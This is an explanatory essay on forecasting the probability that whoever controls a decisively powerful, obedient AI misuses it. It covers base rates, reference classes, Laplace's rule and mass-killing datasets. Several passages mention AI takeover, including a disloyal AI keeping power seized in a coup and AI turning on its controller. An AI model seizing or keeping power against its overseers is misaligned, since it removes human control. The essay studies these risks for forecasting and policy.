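# Estimating how likely controllers of powerful AI are to misuse it

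## What the estimate is of

The estimate is a forecast of the probability that a single person, company board or government in control of an AI system strong enough to override everyone else will cause a catastrophe with it. Nobody has yet controlled such a system, so there are no past cases to consult.

The worry rests on the fact that rulers have long needed other people. Soldiers have to fire and clerks have to process orders, and if enough of them refuse, they will stop a tyrant. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives two examples of how many people's cooperation large undertakings have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. If AI did the same work, a handful of people could go ahead without that cooperation.

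Few careful estimates exist of what people who control powerful AI would do with it. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is one of the longer attempts, and Herd reports finding almost no other close analysis. Published figures differ by orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree about human nature and partly because they are answering different questions.

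### Terms

The *controller* of an AI system is the person or group whose instructions it follows and whom no one else can readily overrule. Legal ownership is a poor guide to who that is. An engineer who has secretly trained the system to be loyal to him may be a controller, but a chief executive is not one if the government can readily shut down the data centre. A board counts as a single controller if its members act together.

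*Powerful AI* is AI that would give its sole holder a decisive advantage over all rivals. If five rivals held the same system, none of them would have that advantage. *Obedient AI* carries out its controller's instructions instead of acting on its own moral judgement. If told to list the dissidents in a city, it lists them. *Catastrophic misuse* is a controller's deliberate use of AI that leads to mass death, permanent rule, extinction or extreme suffering.

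Suppose a forecaster has to estimate how likely a new military ruler is to massacre civilians. She collects a *reference class* of forty earlier military rulers who she thinks resemble him. Ten of them carried out massacres, so the *base rate* is 25%. If she knows nothing else about him yet, 25% is a reasonable *prior*, meaning the probability she assigns before considering evidence specific to the case. Then she learns that he has already shelled a town, and she raises her estimate.

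### Which probability

The estimate is of a conditional probability, the probability of catastrophic misuse given that someone controls powerful AI. It is easy to estimate a different number by mistake.

One such number is the chance that anybody gains this kind of control. 80,000 Hours considers that chance high enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed. AI capabilities may level off, lagging developers may catch up, or voters and regulators may defend the power they have. People tempted to seize power may also hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them. None of this is direct evidence of how a controller would behave. One person may think control very unlikely but misuse nearly certain if it happens, while another thinks control nearly certain but misuse very unlikely. They may report the same overall risk even though they disagree about both probabilities.

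Outsiders can misuse AI without controlling it. If a terrorist gets help with a pathogen from a commercial chatbot, the company can cut him off. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate worries, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. The two risks can move in opposite directions. 80,000 Hours notes that the risk of catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much lower if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities. But that actor's character would matter most in that situation.

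Published figures for "AI misuse" often cover more than misuse by controllers. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts as misuse any existential catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including wars between states, cascading infrastructure failures and mass addiction to virtual companions. An estimate for that whole category is of little use for judging how likely controllers are to misuse AI. It would also be uncertain, since Martin describes his own scores as initial intuition, and the researchers in the 2019 survey he built on rated their confidence in their estimates at a median of 2 out of 7.

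Finally, the estimate excludes the chance that AI acts against its controller. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) treats human and AI takeover as separate events and compares how badly each would turn out. But an attempt at one can lead to the other. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI to carry it out and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check, which makes it easier for a disloyal system to keep the power that was seized. A coup that ends that way counts as AI takeover, not misuse. The two probabilities are still linked, so anything that makes human attempts rarer should lower both.

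### Three outcomes, three different answers

*Mass death by deliberate policy* has the clearest precedents. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Famines are harder to classify. Herd argues that under dictatorships famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, but he concedes that the ratio depends on how many of those deaths the rulers foresaw and accepted. The count therefore depends heavily on what "deliberate" means. The sensible reading includes deaths that a ruler knowingly accepts as a result of a policy and excludes deaths that he honestly failed to foresee, though historians will often be unable to tell the two apart.

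*Permanent rule* is control over most of humanity that the ruled have no means of ending. It need not involve killing anyone. A controller of powerful AI is very close to having it on the first day, because he holds a decisive advantage and nobody can readily overrule him. If he keeps and extends this position, permanent rule follows. Its probability is therefore mostly the probability that he declines to give the power back, and few forecasters would call that small, even those who think well of people.

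*Extinction or extreme suffering* is the worst of the outcomes and the one with the least precedent. A controller with no rivals left has no war to fight, so this outcome would have to come from something he wants or something he fails to care about. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do outright evil from sadism or revenge. But indifference might be enough. Herd's list of dangers includes a basically decent ruler who never recognises that sentient AI systems can be wronged. Whether that is extreme suffering depends on whose suffering the forecaster includes, which she has to decide before she starts.

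These outcomes overlap. A ruler may kill millions on the way to permanent rule, so the three probabilities don't add up to the probability of catastrophe. If someone puts mass death at 10% and permanent rule at 60%, those estimates imply only that the probability of at least one of the two is between 60% and 70%.

Sources differ on how bad it would be if a controller seized power, kept it forever, and governed kindly, with everyone rich and nobody in prison. 80,000 Hours argues that much would still have gone wrong: nearly everyone would have lost any political say, fewer ways of life would survive, and the ruler's moral blind spots might become permanent, as a Victorian's or a Roman's would have if they had held such power. It also grants that people who value political power only as protection against tyranny would see no further loss if the ruler could guarantee everyone's welfare for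 good. Herd classifies futures by whether both the people living in them and the most thoughtful people alive now would approve. The kind autocrat passes that test, even if he makes his subjects celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour. Herd's fairly hopeful forecast is explicitly about one person who holds power for as long as he likes.

Two people could therefore agree on every event of the next thousand years and still give estimates of 5% and 90%. The definition of catastrophic misuse given above counts permanent rule as misuse even if the ruler is kind. A reader who disagrees can drop that outcome and look at the other two, which is a good reason for forecasters to report a separate estimate for each of the three. The definition excludes a coup whose leader rules well for a while and then restores elections that can remove him. Such a coup is still a crime, and a forecaster who counts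 every illegitimate seizure of power as misuse will get an even higher number.

### The basic formula

Candidates for control differ, so the overall risk is a sum over them:

P(catastrophic misuse) = Σᵢ P(i gains control) × P(misuse | i has control)

Each *i* is one possible controller. The sum is valid if the cases are mutually exclusive, so a ruling group is counted once, as a group. Dividing the total by the probability that anyone gains control gives the probability of misuse if someone does, which is the quantity to be estimated. The following example uses invented numbers.

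| Who gains control | Chance of gaining it | Chance of misuse if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected head of government | 6% | 5% | 0.30% |
| Company chief executive | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Officer who seizes power in a coup | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
| Total | 10% | | 1.05% |

The conditional figure is 1.05 divided by 10, or 10.5%. More than half of the probability of misuse comes from the officer, who accounts for only a tenth of the cases of control. If the forecaster had asked how an ordinary politician or executive would behave, she would have answered 5%, about half the correct figure. Davidson makes this point when he compares takeovers. He argues that the relevant human is the average person who would actually seize power, who is probably less moral than the average person.

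The second factor comes apart further. For a given controller,

P(misuse) = P(wants to) × P(no one stops them, if they want to) × P(succeeds, if no one stops them)

"Wants to" covers cruel rulers and also those who would prefer that nobody died but give the order anyway. The phrase doesn't specify a time period, which an estimate needs to do. If a controller had a 1% chance each year of turning to catastrophic misuse, the chance would be just under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. This assumes a constant yearly risk, though Herd expects secure rulers to improve with time.

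If the definitions are fully met, the other two factors are close to one, because nobody can readily overrule a controller, obedient AI doesn't refuse, and a decisive advantage should be enough to finish most things. The estimate then depends almost entirely on what the controller wants. Real cases will probably be messier, with a legislature that still half functions or an army that is only partly automated, and the estimate may then depend heavily on the chance that someone stops the controller. Which factor matters most also depends on the outcome. The desire to stay in charge is common, but staying in charge forever is hard. A controller who wanted to torture people on a vast scale would meet few practical obstacles, though one hopes that desire is very rare.

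### What depends on the number

The first decision is whether developers should make AI obey its controllers or give it values of its own. Obedient AI does what its controller wants. AI with its own values can refuse, which lowers the chance of misuse, but developers may get the values wrong and produce a system that pursues goals nobody chose. Suppose both failures are equally bad. If the probability that a controller misuses AI is 1%, then trying to build in good values is safer only if the attempt fails less than 1% of the time. If the probability is 40%, the attempt could fail often and still be safer. But the failures may not be equally bad. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover is the less bad of the two, partly because developers reward their systems for kindness, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. He calls his piece a rough research note and warns that later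 systems may get much less of that training.

Some developers already mix the two designs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company intends for its AI model Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, highlights a passage in that document where Anthropic tells Claude to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even when Anthropic itself asks. In the formula's terms, this instruction is an attempt to lower the chance that no one stops the controller. It does so only as far as the training worked (Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the document), and only while the controller can't train the refusal away.

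The second decision is how widely to spread control, and the risk depends on whether each holder can act alone or all must agree. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of wanting catastrophe. If 200 people each hold AI with which any one of them could cause it, the chance that at least one wants to is 87%. If three people hold a single system that acts only when all agree, the chance that all three want catastrophe is one in a million. The second figure is too low, since people who share power tend to have picked each other, but requiring agreement still reduces the risk. Herd fears the first arrangement enough to prefer very few holders, and he thinks a small cooperative group is probably safer than one person.

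Spreading the use of AI is different from spreading control of it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes that ordinary people use very capable AI through a central authority that blocks dangerous applications, and argues that most of them might do well even under a dictatorial monopoly because resources would be so abundant. Whether the proposal is sound depends on how likely the central authority is to misuse the AI, since it would be the controller.

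*The value of moral diversity*, from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the outcome and estimates how many powerholders would be most likely to bring about a nearly ideal future. The estimate is between ten thousand and a million, if the powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The calculation leaves out unfairness, illegitimacy and the kind of person who tends to win a struggle for power, and its author expects that including them would favour spreading power even more widely.

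## Turning past cases into a probability

Nobody has yet controlled powerful AI, so a forecaster has to start with the record of people who held other kinds of power and decide how far it applies to controllers of AI.

### From a list of rulers to a number

The usual procedure is to choose a reference class, define the event, count its occurrences, smooth the count, and adjust for differences. The numbers in the following example are invented.

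The forecaster's reference class is everyone who ruled a country of at least a million people between 1800 and 2000 and faced no court, parliament or party that could remove him. She defines the event as the deaths of at least 50,000 civilians that the ruler ordered or knowingly accepted. The answer also depends on whether she counts rulers or years of rule. If she counts years, a man who ruled for forty years carries forty times the weight of one who ruled for a single year.

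She then lists every ruler who fits, including those she had never heard of. She finds 30, of whom 6 caused deaths on that scale. The raw share is 20%, but raw shares from small samples are unreliable, especially at the extremes. If none of the thirty had killed anyone, the share would be 0%, and she would have to call the event impossible on the strength of thirty cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a remedy in the eighteenth century. If an event happened in *s* of *n* cases, his rule gives the probability of it happening in the next case as

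P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 6 rulers out of 30, the rule gives 7/32, or 22%. The rule follows from assuming that, before the count, every underlying rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After the count, each rate *p* has weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of *p* under those weights is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary rulers to the list, one who killed and one who didn't.

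The last step is to adjust for whatever makes the new case different. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. The analyst multiplies the prior odds by how much more often the new evidence appears before the event than when the event doesn't happen. A probability of 22% is odds of 7 to 25. Suppose the new ruler has already shelled a town, and rulers who went on to mass killing were three times as likely to have done that as rulers who did not. The odds become 21 to 25, or 46%. If the analyst then learns that he boasted about the shelling, she can't multiply by three again, because rulers who shell towns often boast about it and the boast adds little new evidence.

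Adjusting for AI is harder, because no past ruler had it and the multiplier has to come from reasoning about causes. For example, a count of massacres leaves out rulers who wanted to commit one but were stopped. If others stopped half of those who wanted to, then 12 of the 30 wanted to, and the figure for a controller whom nobody can stop is nearer 40% than 20%. Thwarted intentions leave few records, so she would probably have to guess what fraction were stopped.

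### Which class?

The Victorian logician John Venn described the basic difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These statistics can both be true, but they support opposite answers to whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should move there.

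Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if there were reliable statistics on them. But each extra detail shrinks the class, and the narrowest class contains only Smith. A future controller of powerful AI might be at once an elected president, a former software executive, a man over sixty and the first holder of a new weapon. Each description has its own base rate, and nobody has statistics on people who fit all of them.

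Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises for rival theories, including those that treat probability as degree of belief, whenever they are informative enough to guide anyone. He thinks half of the problem disappears if all probability is conditional, because the probability of misuse given an elected president and the probability of misuse given a software executive are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. He concedes that he hasn't solved the practical half, which is how a forecaster should decide which of these probabilities to act on.

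Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, though these tools can't settle the probability for a single individual. A bank with a million borrowers can check its predictions against what happened, find the groups where they were wrong and correct them. But powerful AI may only ever have one controller or a handful, and there are no outcomes yet to check predictions against.

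With so much freedom to choose a reference class, two people can keep answering each other with different ones. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever gain a decisive advantage can point to wealth among individuals or power among nations, where a single holder rarely has most of the total, and an opponent can point to biological species, where one does. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, discusses this objection, commonly called "reference-class tennis", and doesn't find it very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number. The last benefit seems the most secure, because the range depends on which classes someone thought to include.

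### The outside view

Much of the argument for starting with a class of past cases comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people who make predictions focus on the details of the case in front of them and neglect the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman often illustrated this with a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. One of them, an expert on curricula, knew how comparable teams had done but recalled it only after making his own optimistic guess. About 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years.

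In a 1993 paper with Dan Lovallo, Kahneman called reasoning from the details the *inside view* and reasoning from similar cases the *outside view*. He wrote that the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate if people apply both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff relies on that paper and on Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it.

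Curriculum teams are common, though, and the expert had watched several finish. A first controller of powerful AI would have no direct precedent. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), who forecasts AI progress, quotes someone who claimed that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to far beyond human ability) must use the outside view because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo calls this "exactly backwards". The outside view would work much better if there had been plenty of takeoffs to study.

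Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people now use "outside view" for many different methods, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, deferring to experts, correcting a bias they suspect in themselves, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The psychological evidence supports reference classes, but the other methods gain credibility from sharing the name. Someone who claims that, on the outside view, a company chief executive is unlikely to become a tyrant may have counted what executives did when they gained political power, or may just find the idea far-fetched. A forecaster should give those two grounds very different weight. Kokotajlo recommends that people permanently drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

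One reviewer of the essay objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving up those words, and said it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another kept using the labels to distinguish looking for patterns from looking for mechanisms, a distinction he found real, but he didn't assume that patterns are the better guide. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. For estimating misuse, asking speakers what they mean gives most of the benefit, provided that people actually do it.

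### Events that have never happened

No ruler has ever held permanent power over most of humanity or caused human extinction, so *s* is zero for both events and Laplace's rule reduces to 1/(n + 2). The rule would give a probability of 3.1% with 30 hypothetical past cases, and 0.33% with 300.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every rate was equally likely at the outset. Other starting assumptions are just as reasonable, and some can be expressed by replacing the 1 in Laplace's formula with a number *a*, so that it becomes (s + a)/(n + 2a). Setting *a* to one half gives the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice among statisticians. Setting it to 0.1 suits someone who thinks that most things either almost never happen or almost always do.

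| Invented count | Laplace (a = 1) | Jeffreys (a = 0.5) | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| 0 of 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.33% |
| 0 of 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.033% |

The choice of prior hardly matters when the sample contains six events, but it changes the estimated probability almost tenfold when the sample contains none. The number of trials has a similarly large effect when there are no events, and that number depends as much on how a trial is defined as on history.

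Freitas-Groff ran into this when he asked how likely a threatening invention is to cause human extinction within ten years. He picked out inventions from a historical timeline that might plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction, then applied the Jeffreys prior to their record of no extinctions. The same history gave 4.5% when he counted broad categories of invention (his formula implies there were ten), 0.5% when he counted roughly ninety individual inventions, and 5.9% with a third way of counting. He also calculated how high the rate could be before a record of no extinctions became very surprising. For the ten categories, this was 37%, at which there would still be about a 1% chance that none of them caused extinction. He suggests treating the Jeffreys figures as upper bounds because they ignore all other evidence, such as how long humanity has survived.

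Rulers raise the same difficulty. Genghis Khan could not have killed everyone on Earth, so the fact that he didn't is no evidence about how someone with the means would behave. About twenty American and Soviet or Russian leaders have held very large nuclear arsenals. If only they count as trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4.5%. If all of, say, 3,000 recorded rulers count, it gives 0.03%. Neither estimate is very reliable. The smaller class is more relevant, but even those arsenals probably could not have killed everybody, and every leader who held one faced an enemy who could strike back.

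### Thirty rulers, ten cases

Laplace's rule treats thirty rulers as thirty independent pieces of evidence, but rulers are seldom that independent. Three Kims have ruled North Korea, and the second and third inherited the first one's army, prison camps and ideology. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot all forced farmers into collectives, and Mao had Stalin's example to draw on. Leaders on the same side of a war often follow the same orders and make the same excuses. If one member of such a group commits a massacre, that is evidence that the others were also more likely to commit one.

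The effective sample size corrects for this. When *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the thirty invented rulers came from six dynasties of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each dynasty. The effective sample size is 30/3, or 10, so the forecaster has the equivalent of 2 killers in 10 cases instead of 6 in 30. Her estimate rises only from 22% to 25%, but her uncertainty grows a lot. With thirty independent cases and Laplace's starting assumption, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate lies between 11% and 35%. With ten, the range is 8% to 47%. For an event that never happened in any of the cases, the estimate rises more, from 3.1% to 8.3%, because ten cases without the event are weaker evidence than thirty.

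Nobody knows the true correlation among rulers, so it makes sense to try several values. A cruder check is to count each dynasty, war or ideology only once and see how many cases remain.

### What the record leaves out

If a medieval ruler had killed everyone, nobody would now be compiling lists of medieval rulers. Any such list will therefore show no such case, however large the danger was, so a forecaster can't infer the size of the danger from the clean record alone. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies. Some hold that a person's own existence is evidence that the danger was low, since safer histories contain more people.

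Freitas-Groff raises the effect as a reason why natural risks may look small, and argues that it matters less for recent man-made ones. The effect is weaker over a short period. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1% a year since 1950, humanity would still have had about a 93% chance of surviving until now, so few of the possible histories would have left no one to observe them. The effect also matters much less for mass death and permanent rule, because survivors can record a massacre and people living under a permanent world ruler would presumably know it.

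Ordinary gaps in the records probably distort a count of rulers more. Chroniclers wrote about conquest and slaughter and passed over quiet reigns. For example, if 20 of 100 rulers carried out massacres, and records survive for 18 of those 20 but only 40 of the other 80, a historian will find 18 killers among 58 rulers and report 31% instead of 20%. Senators wrote much of what survives about the Roman emperors, and they especially disliked emperors who executed senators. The bias can also run the other way. Regimes hide their killings, and when the victims had no writing, the killers' account may be the only one.

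It helps to start with a list compiled for another purpose, such as a king list or a register of heads of state, and then look up each ruler's conduct. Rulers about whom nothing is known should stay on the list as unknowns, because deleting them would bring back the chroniclers' bias.

### Samples and analogies

By listing successful takeovers, a writer can easily build an impressive argument that a small group with an edge will take complete control. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small expedition and many local allies. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with a few hundred men and took over a state of millions. A few thousand Normans and their allies won at Hastings and then ruled England. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks occupied Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations before larger parties could organise a response.

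But the list includes only successes, so it can't show how often such expeditions succeed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Such lists rarely include him because he failed. Applying Laplace's rule to the four successes above would give 5/6, or 83%, but that figure reflects only how the writer chose the examples. To estimate how often small expeditions conquer empires, one would have to list all the comparable expeditions, including the many whose members drowned, starved or went home.

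Analogies are still useful. They prove that a thing can happen, which is enough to refute the claim that a few hundred people could never take over a large state. They can also show how it happens, for example through the capture of the one man whose orders everybody follows. Kokotajlo describes analogy as like a reference class but with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the resemblance weaker. That seems fair as long as nobody uses the analogy to calculate a probability.

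### Averaging several classes

A forecaster can use several reference classes and average the results instead of defending one class. Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman AI in a study that won a second prize in a 2023 essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI would be if someone developed AGI by 2070, where AGI means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023).

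He looked for classes of past events that the arrival of such AI might resemble. One class is the appearance of a newly intelligent species and what happened to the other species around it. For example, many other large animals died out when humans spread across the world. For each class, he collected several estimates of how often extinction, or something like it, followed. His averages for a fifty-year period were as follows.

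| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Deaths from existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Weighted average of classes | 3.8% | 0.03% |

He started from equal weights. Where two estimates measured much the same thing, he cut their weight in proportion, applying the idea of effective sample size to whole classes. He also gave extra weight to classes he thought were more informative, ranking newly capable species first and known extinction threats second. He published the spreadsheet so that others could change the weights.

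The two columns differ because a single tiny estimate lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are, while the geometric mean multiplies the odds and takes a root. For two classes at 10% and 0.001%, with equal weight, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with the next smallest value.

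In the bottom row the arithmetic mean is more than a hundred times the geometric mean, which is why his headline figure is a mean somewhere between 0.03% and 4%. The better choice depends on what the weights represent. If they are the forecaster's probabilities that each class is the right guide, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling the opinions of several people who have each already considered all the evidence. Weights on reference classes are more like the forecaster's probabilities, so anyone applying the method to human controllers should probably lean towards the arithmetic mean, even though it gives the more alarming number.

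Freitas-Groff's numbers are estimates of how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and, in a separate set that averages 16% to 26%, what share of humanity's resources it would come to control. Neither is the probability that a person with obedient AI would misuse it, so the numbers themselves can't be reused here. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and he doesn't recommend his priors as the final word even on his own question.

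### Tests of a usable class

A forecaster should define the reference class before she counts cases. If she starts with Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot and then asks what kind of ruler they were, she will end up with a class made up entirely of mass murderers. Even an honest forecaster can go wrong, because she has to decide questions such as whether a regent or a colonial governor counts. Ten yes-or-no questions like these allow 1,024 different classes, and someone who tries enough of them will find one that gives the rate she expected. She can guard against this by writing down the definitions first and asking someone who doesn't know her view to classify the cases.

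The class also needs a denominator, which is a complete list of everyone who could have done the act in question, whether or not they did. Where a full list is impossible, a random sample of that group is an adequate substitute, but a collection of famous cases is not, however long it is.

The members of a reference class should share the causes that matter with the case she wants to forecast. Smith's consumption presumably matters more than his nationality to how the air of Madeira will affect him. For misuse of power, the obvious candidates are whether anyone could stop the person, how he came to power and what he stood to gain from killing. Chief executives of large companies resemble some likely controllers of AI in career and temperament, but courts, boards and competitors restrain them. Absolute monarchs had far fewer restraints, but most of them inherited their position. No class will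 match on everything, so she should work out whether each mismatch raises or lowers the estimate. Some classes match on so little that they are hardly worth including. Freitas-Groff ranked product defects, a class in which he included recalls of cars and meat, close to the bottom for usefulness.

Finally, the estimate should change little when the definition changes slightly. She can lower the threshold from 50,000 deaths to 20,000, start in 1850 instead of 1800, or leave out one dynasty. If 22% becomes 18% or 27%, the class is usable. If the result ranges from 5% to 60%, she should report that range and no single figure. One of Freitas-Groff's own estimates shows how much the result can vary. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average is about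 6% per great ape species. Averaged over the roughly 450 species of primate instead, it is 0.11%.

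## What rulers with few checks have done

Political scientists have compiled several lists of governments that killed civilians on a large scale. The lists count different things, so the base rate depends on which one a forecaster picks.

### The main datasets

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied genocides and *politicides*, which are attempts to destroy a group because of its politics. She set no minimum number of deaths, but the killing had to be a sustained policy, which rules out isolated massacres however many people died. The killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini counts because the regime sustained it as a policy. Her list has 37 episodes, the earliest in Sudan in 1956 and the latest in Serbia in 1998.

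Harff then asked which political crises end this way. Of 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 (28%) led to genocide or politicide. The odds were three and a half times as high in autocracies as in full or partial democracies. In her model, a country in crisis with none of six risk factors has about a 3% chance of such killing, and autocracy alone raises that to 9%. A country with a violent recent past and little foreign trade has an 11% chance, or 30% if it is also an autocracy. These figures all apply to countries already in crisis. Full democracies rarely get into one, so the overall gap between autocracies and democracies is wider than the odds suggest.

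The model is weaker than it looks. It classified 92 of the 126 crises correctly. Always predicting "no genocide" would have been right for 91, though it would have missed every genocide. In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) re-examined the model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. His revision also cast doubt on two of the six risk factors, past genocide and rule by an ethnic minority.

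Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino instead set a minimum death toll, counting an episode when agents of a state intentionally kill at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group in their own country. The episode begins in the first year with 100 such deaths and ends once the toll stays below 100 a year for three years. Their data start in 1945 and contain on the order of a hundred episodes. The data leave out killings by rebels and the killing of foreigners in wars.

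The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but it requires the deaths to occur within a year and includes killings by rebels and militias. According to its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), about 1.4% of countries see a new mass killing in an average year. The next edition, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), ranks Myanmar, Chad, Sudan and India as the countries most at risk. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* gives India's risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026, the highest for any country without large-scale violence already under way. India has competitive elections and a very large population. The project's model uses population as a predictor, but the project warns that its predictors aren't necessarily causes. The project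 doesn't publish a separate rate for autocracies.

Rudolph Rummel made the widest count. He coined the word *democide* for any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including deaths from reckless treatment in labour camps and from famines it deliberately caused. He put the total from 1900 to the late 1980s at 169 million and later raised it to 262 million. He attributed roughly 138 million of the original total to totalitarian regimes, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

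| What the dataset counts | Minimum deaths | Start of data | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocides and politicides | None | 1955 | 37 episodes |
| State-led mass killings | 1,000 | 1945 | About 100 episodes |
| Mass killings by states or rebels | 1,000 within a year | 1960 | New ones in 1.4% of countries a year |
| Democide | None | 1900 | 169 million deaths, later 262 million |

In a later chapter on Rummel's work, Harff recalls her complaint that his death tolls nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses. She has since grown more sympathetic, because perpetrators seldom keep honest records and he reported ranges. Even careful estimates can differ widely, as they do for Cambodia. Rummel attributed about 3.2 million deaths there to democide. Harff began with a range of 1.9 to 3 million and lowered it after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

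The two also disagree about what the figures mean. Rummel concluded that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". Harff replies that Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan are about as authoritarian as states get, yet their executions number only in the hundreds, while democratic Sri Lanka killed at least 13,000 people in a few months of 1989 and 1990. She thinks power permits mass killing but something else has to cause it. Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* supports her view, finding that civil war predicted the start of genocides and politicides more consistently than the concentration of power did. But in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009), Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago found that switching between Rummel's data and the genocide and politicide data can significantly change which factors seem to predict mass killing.

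Most of this research compares countries, but the question about controllers concerns individuals. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, compared rulers between 1955 and 2004. Those who had come to power by revolution were more likely than others to start a genocide or politicide. Their risk was still higher when they had ruled for ten to twenty-five years, so the chaos after a revolution can't be the whole explanation. Rulers who had seized power in other irregular ways, such as ordinary coups, showed no significant increase. Among the revolutionaries, the increase was significant only for those with an *exclusionary ideology*, a creed that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people.

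### One list, four rates

The base rate calculated from Harff's list depends heavily on whether the denominator is country-years, rulers or people. The figures used here for each are rough. In a typical year between 1955 and 2001, about 130 countries had more than half a million people, which makes some 6,000 country-years. If rulers stayed in power for four years on average, there were about 1,500 of them. Around 8.5 billion people were alive at some point during the period.

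The numerators come from the list. Thirty-five rulers or ruling groups started the 37 episodes, because Mao and Suharto each started two. Suharto commanded the army in 1965 but wasn't yet president. The death tolls total 11 to 17 million.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per ruler | 35 of 1,500 | 2.3% |
| Per country-year | 37 of 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Per person ruled, risk of being killed | 14 million of 8.5 billion | 0.16% |
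| Per person ruled, living under such a ruler in 1970 | 1.1 billion of 3.7 billion | 30% |

All four rates are based on the same killings, but the highest is almost two hundred times the lowest. The last rate is so high because Mao alone ruled more than a fifth of humanity.

A subject would care most about the per-person risk of death. That risk is a poor measure of how rulers behave, because a ruler who murders a tenth of a small country's people barely changes the worldwide figure. It also varies greatly from year to year. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that one-sided violence killed over 76,000 people in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide. That is still only about one person in 110,000 worldwide.

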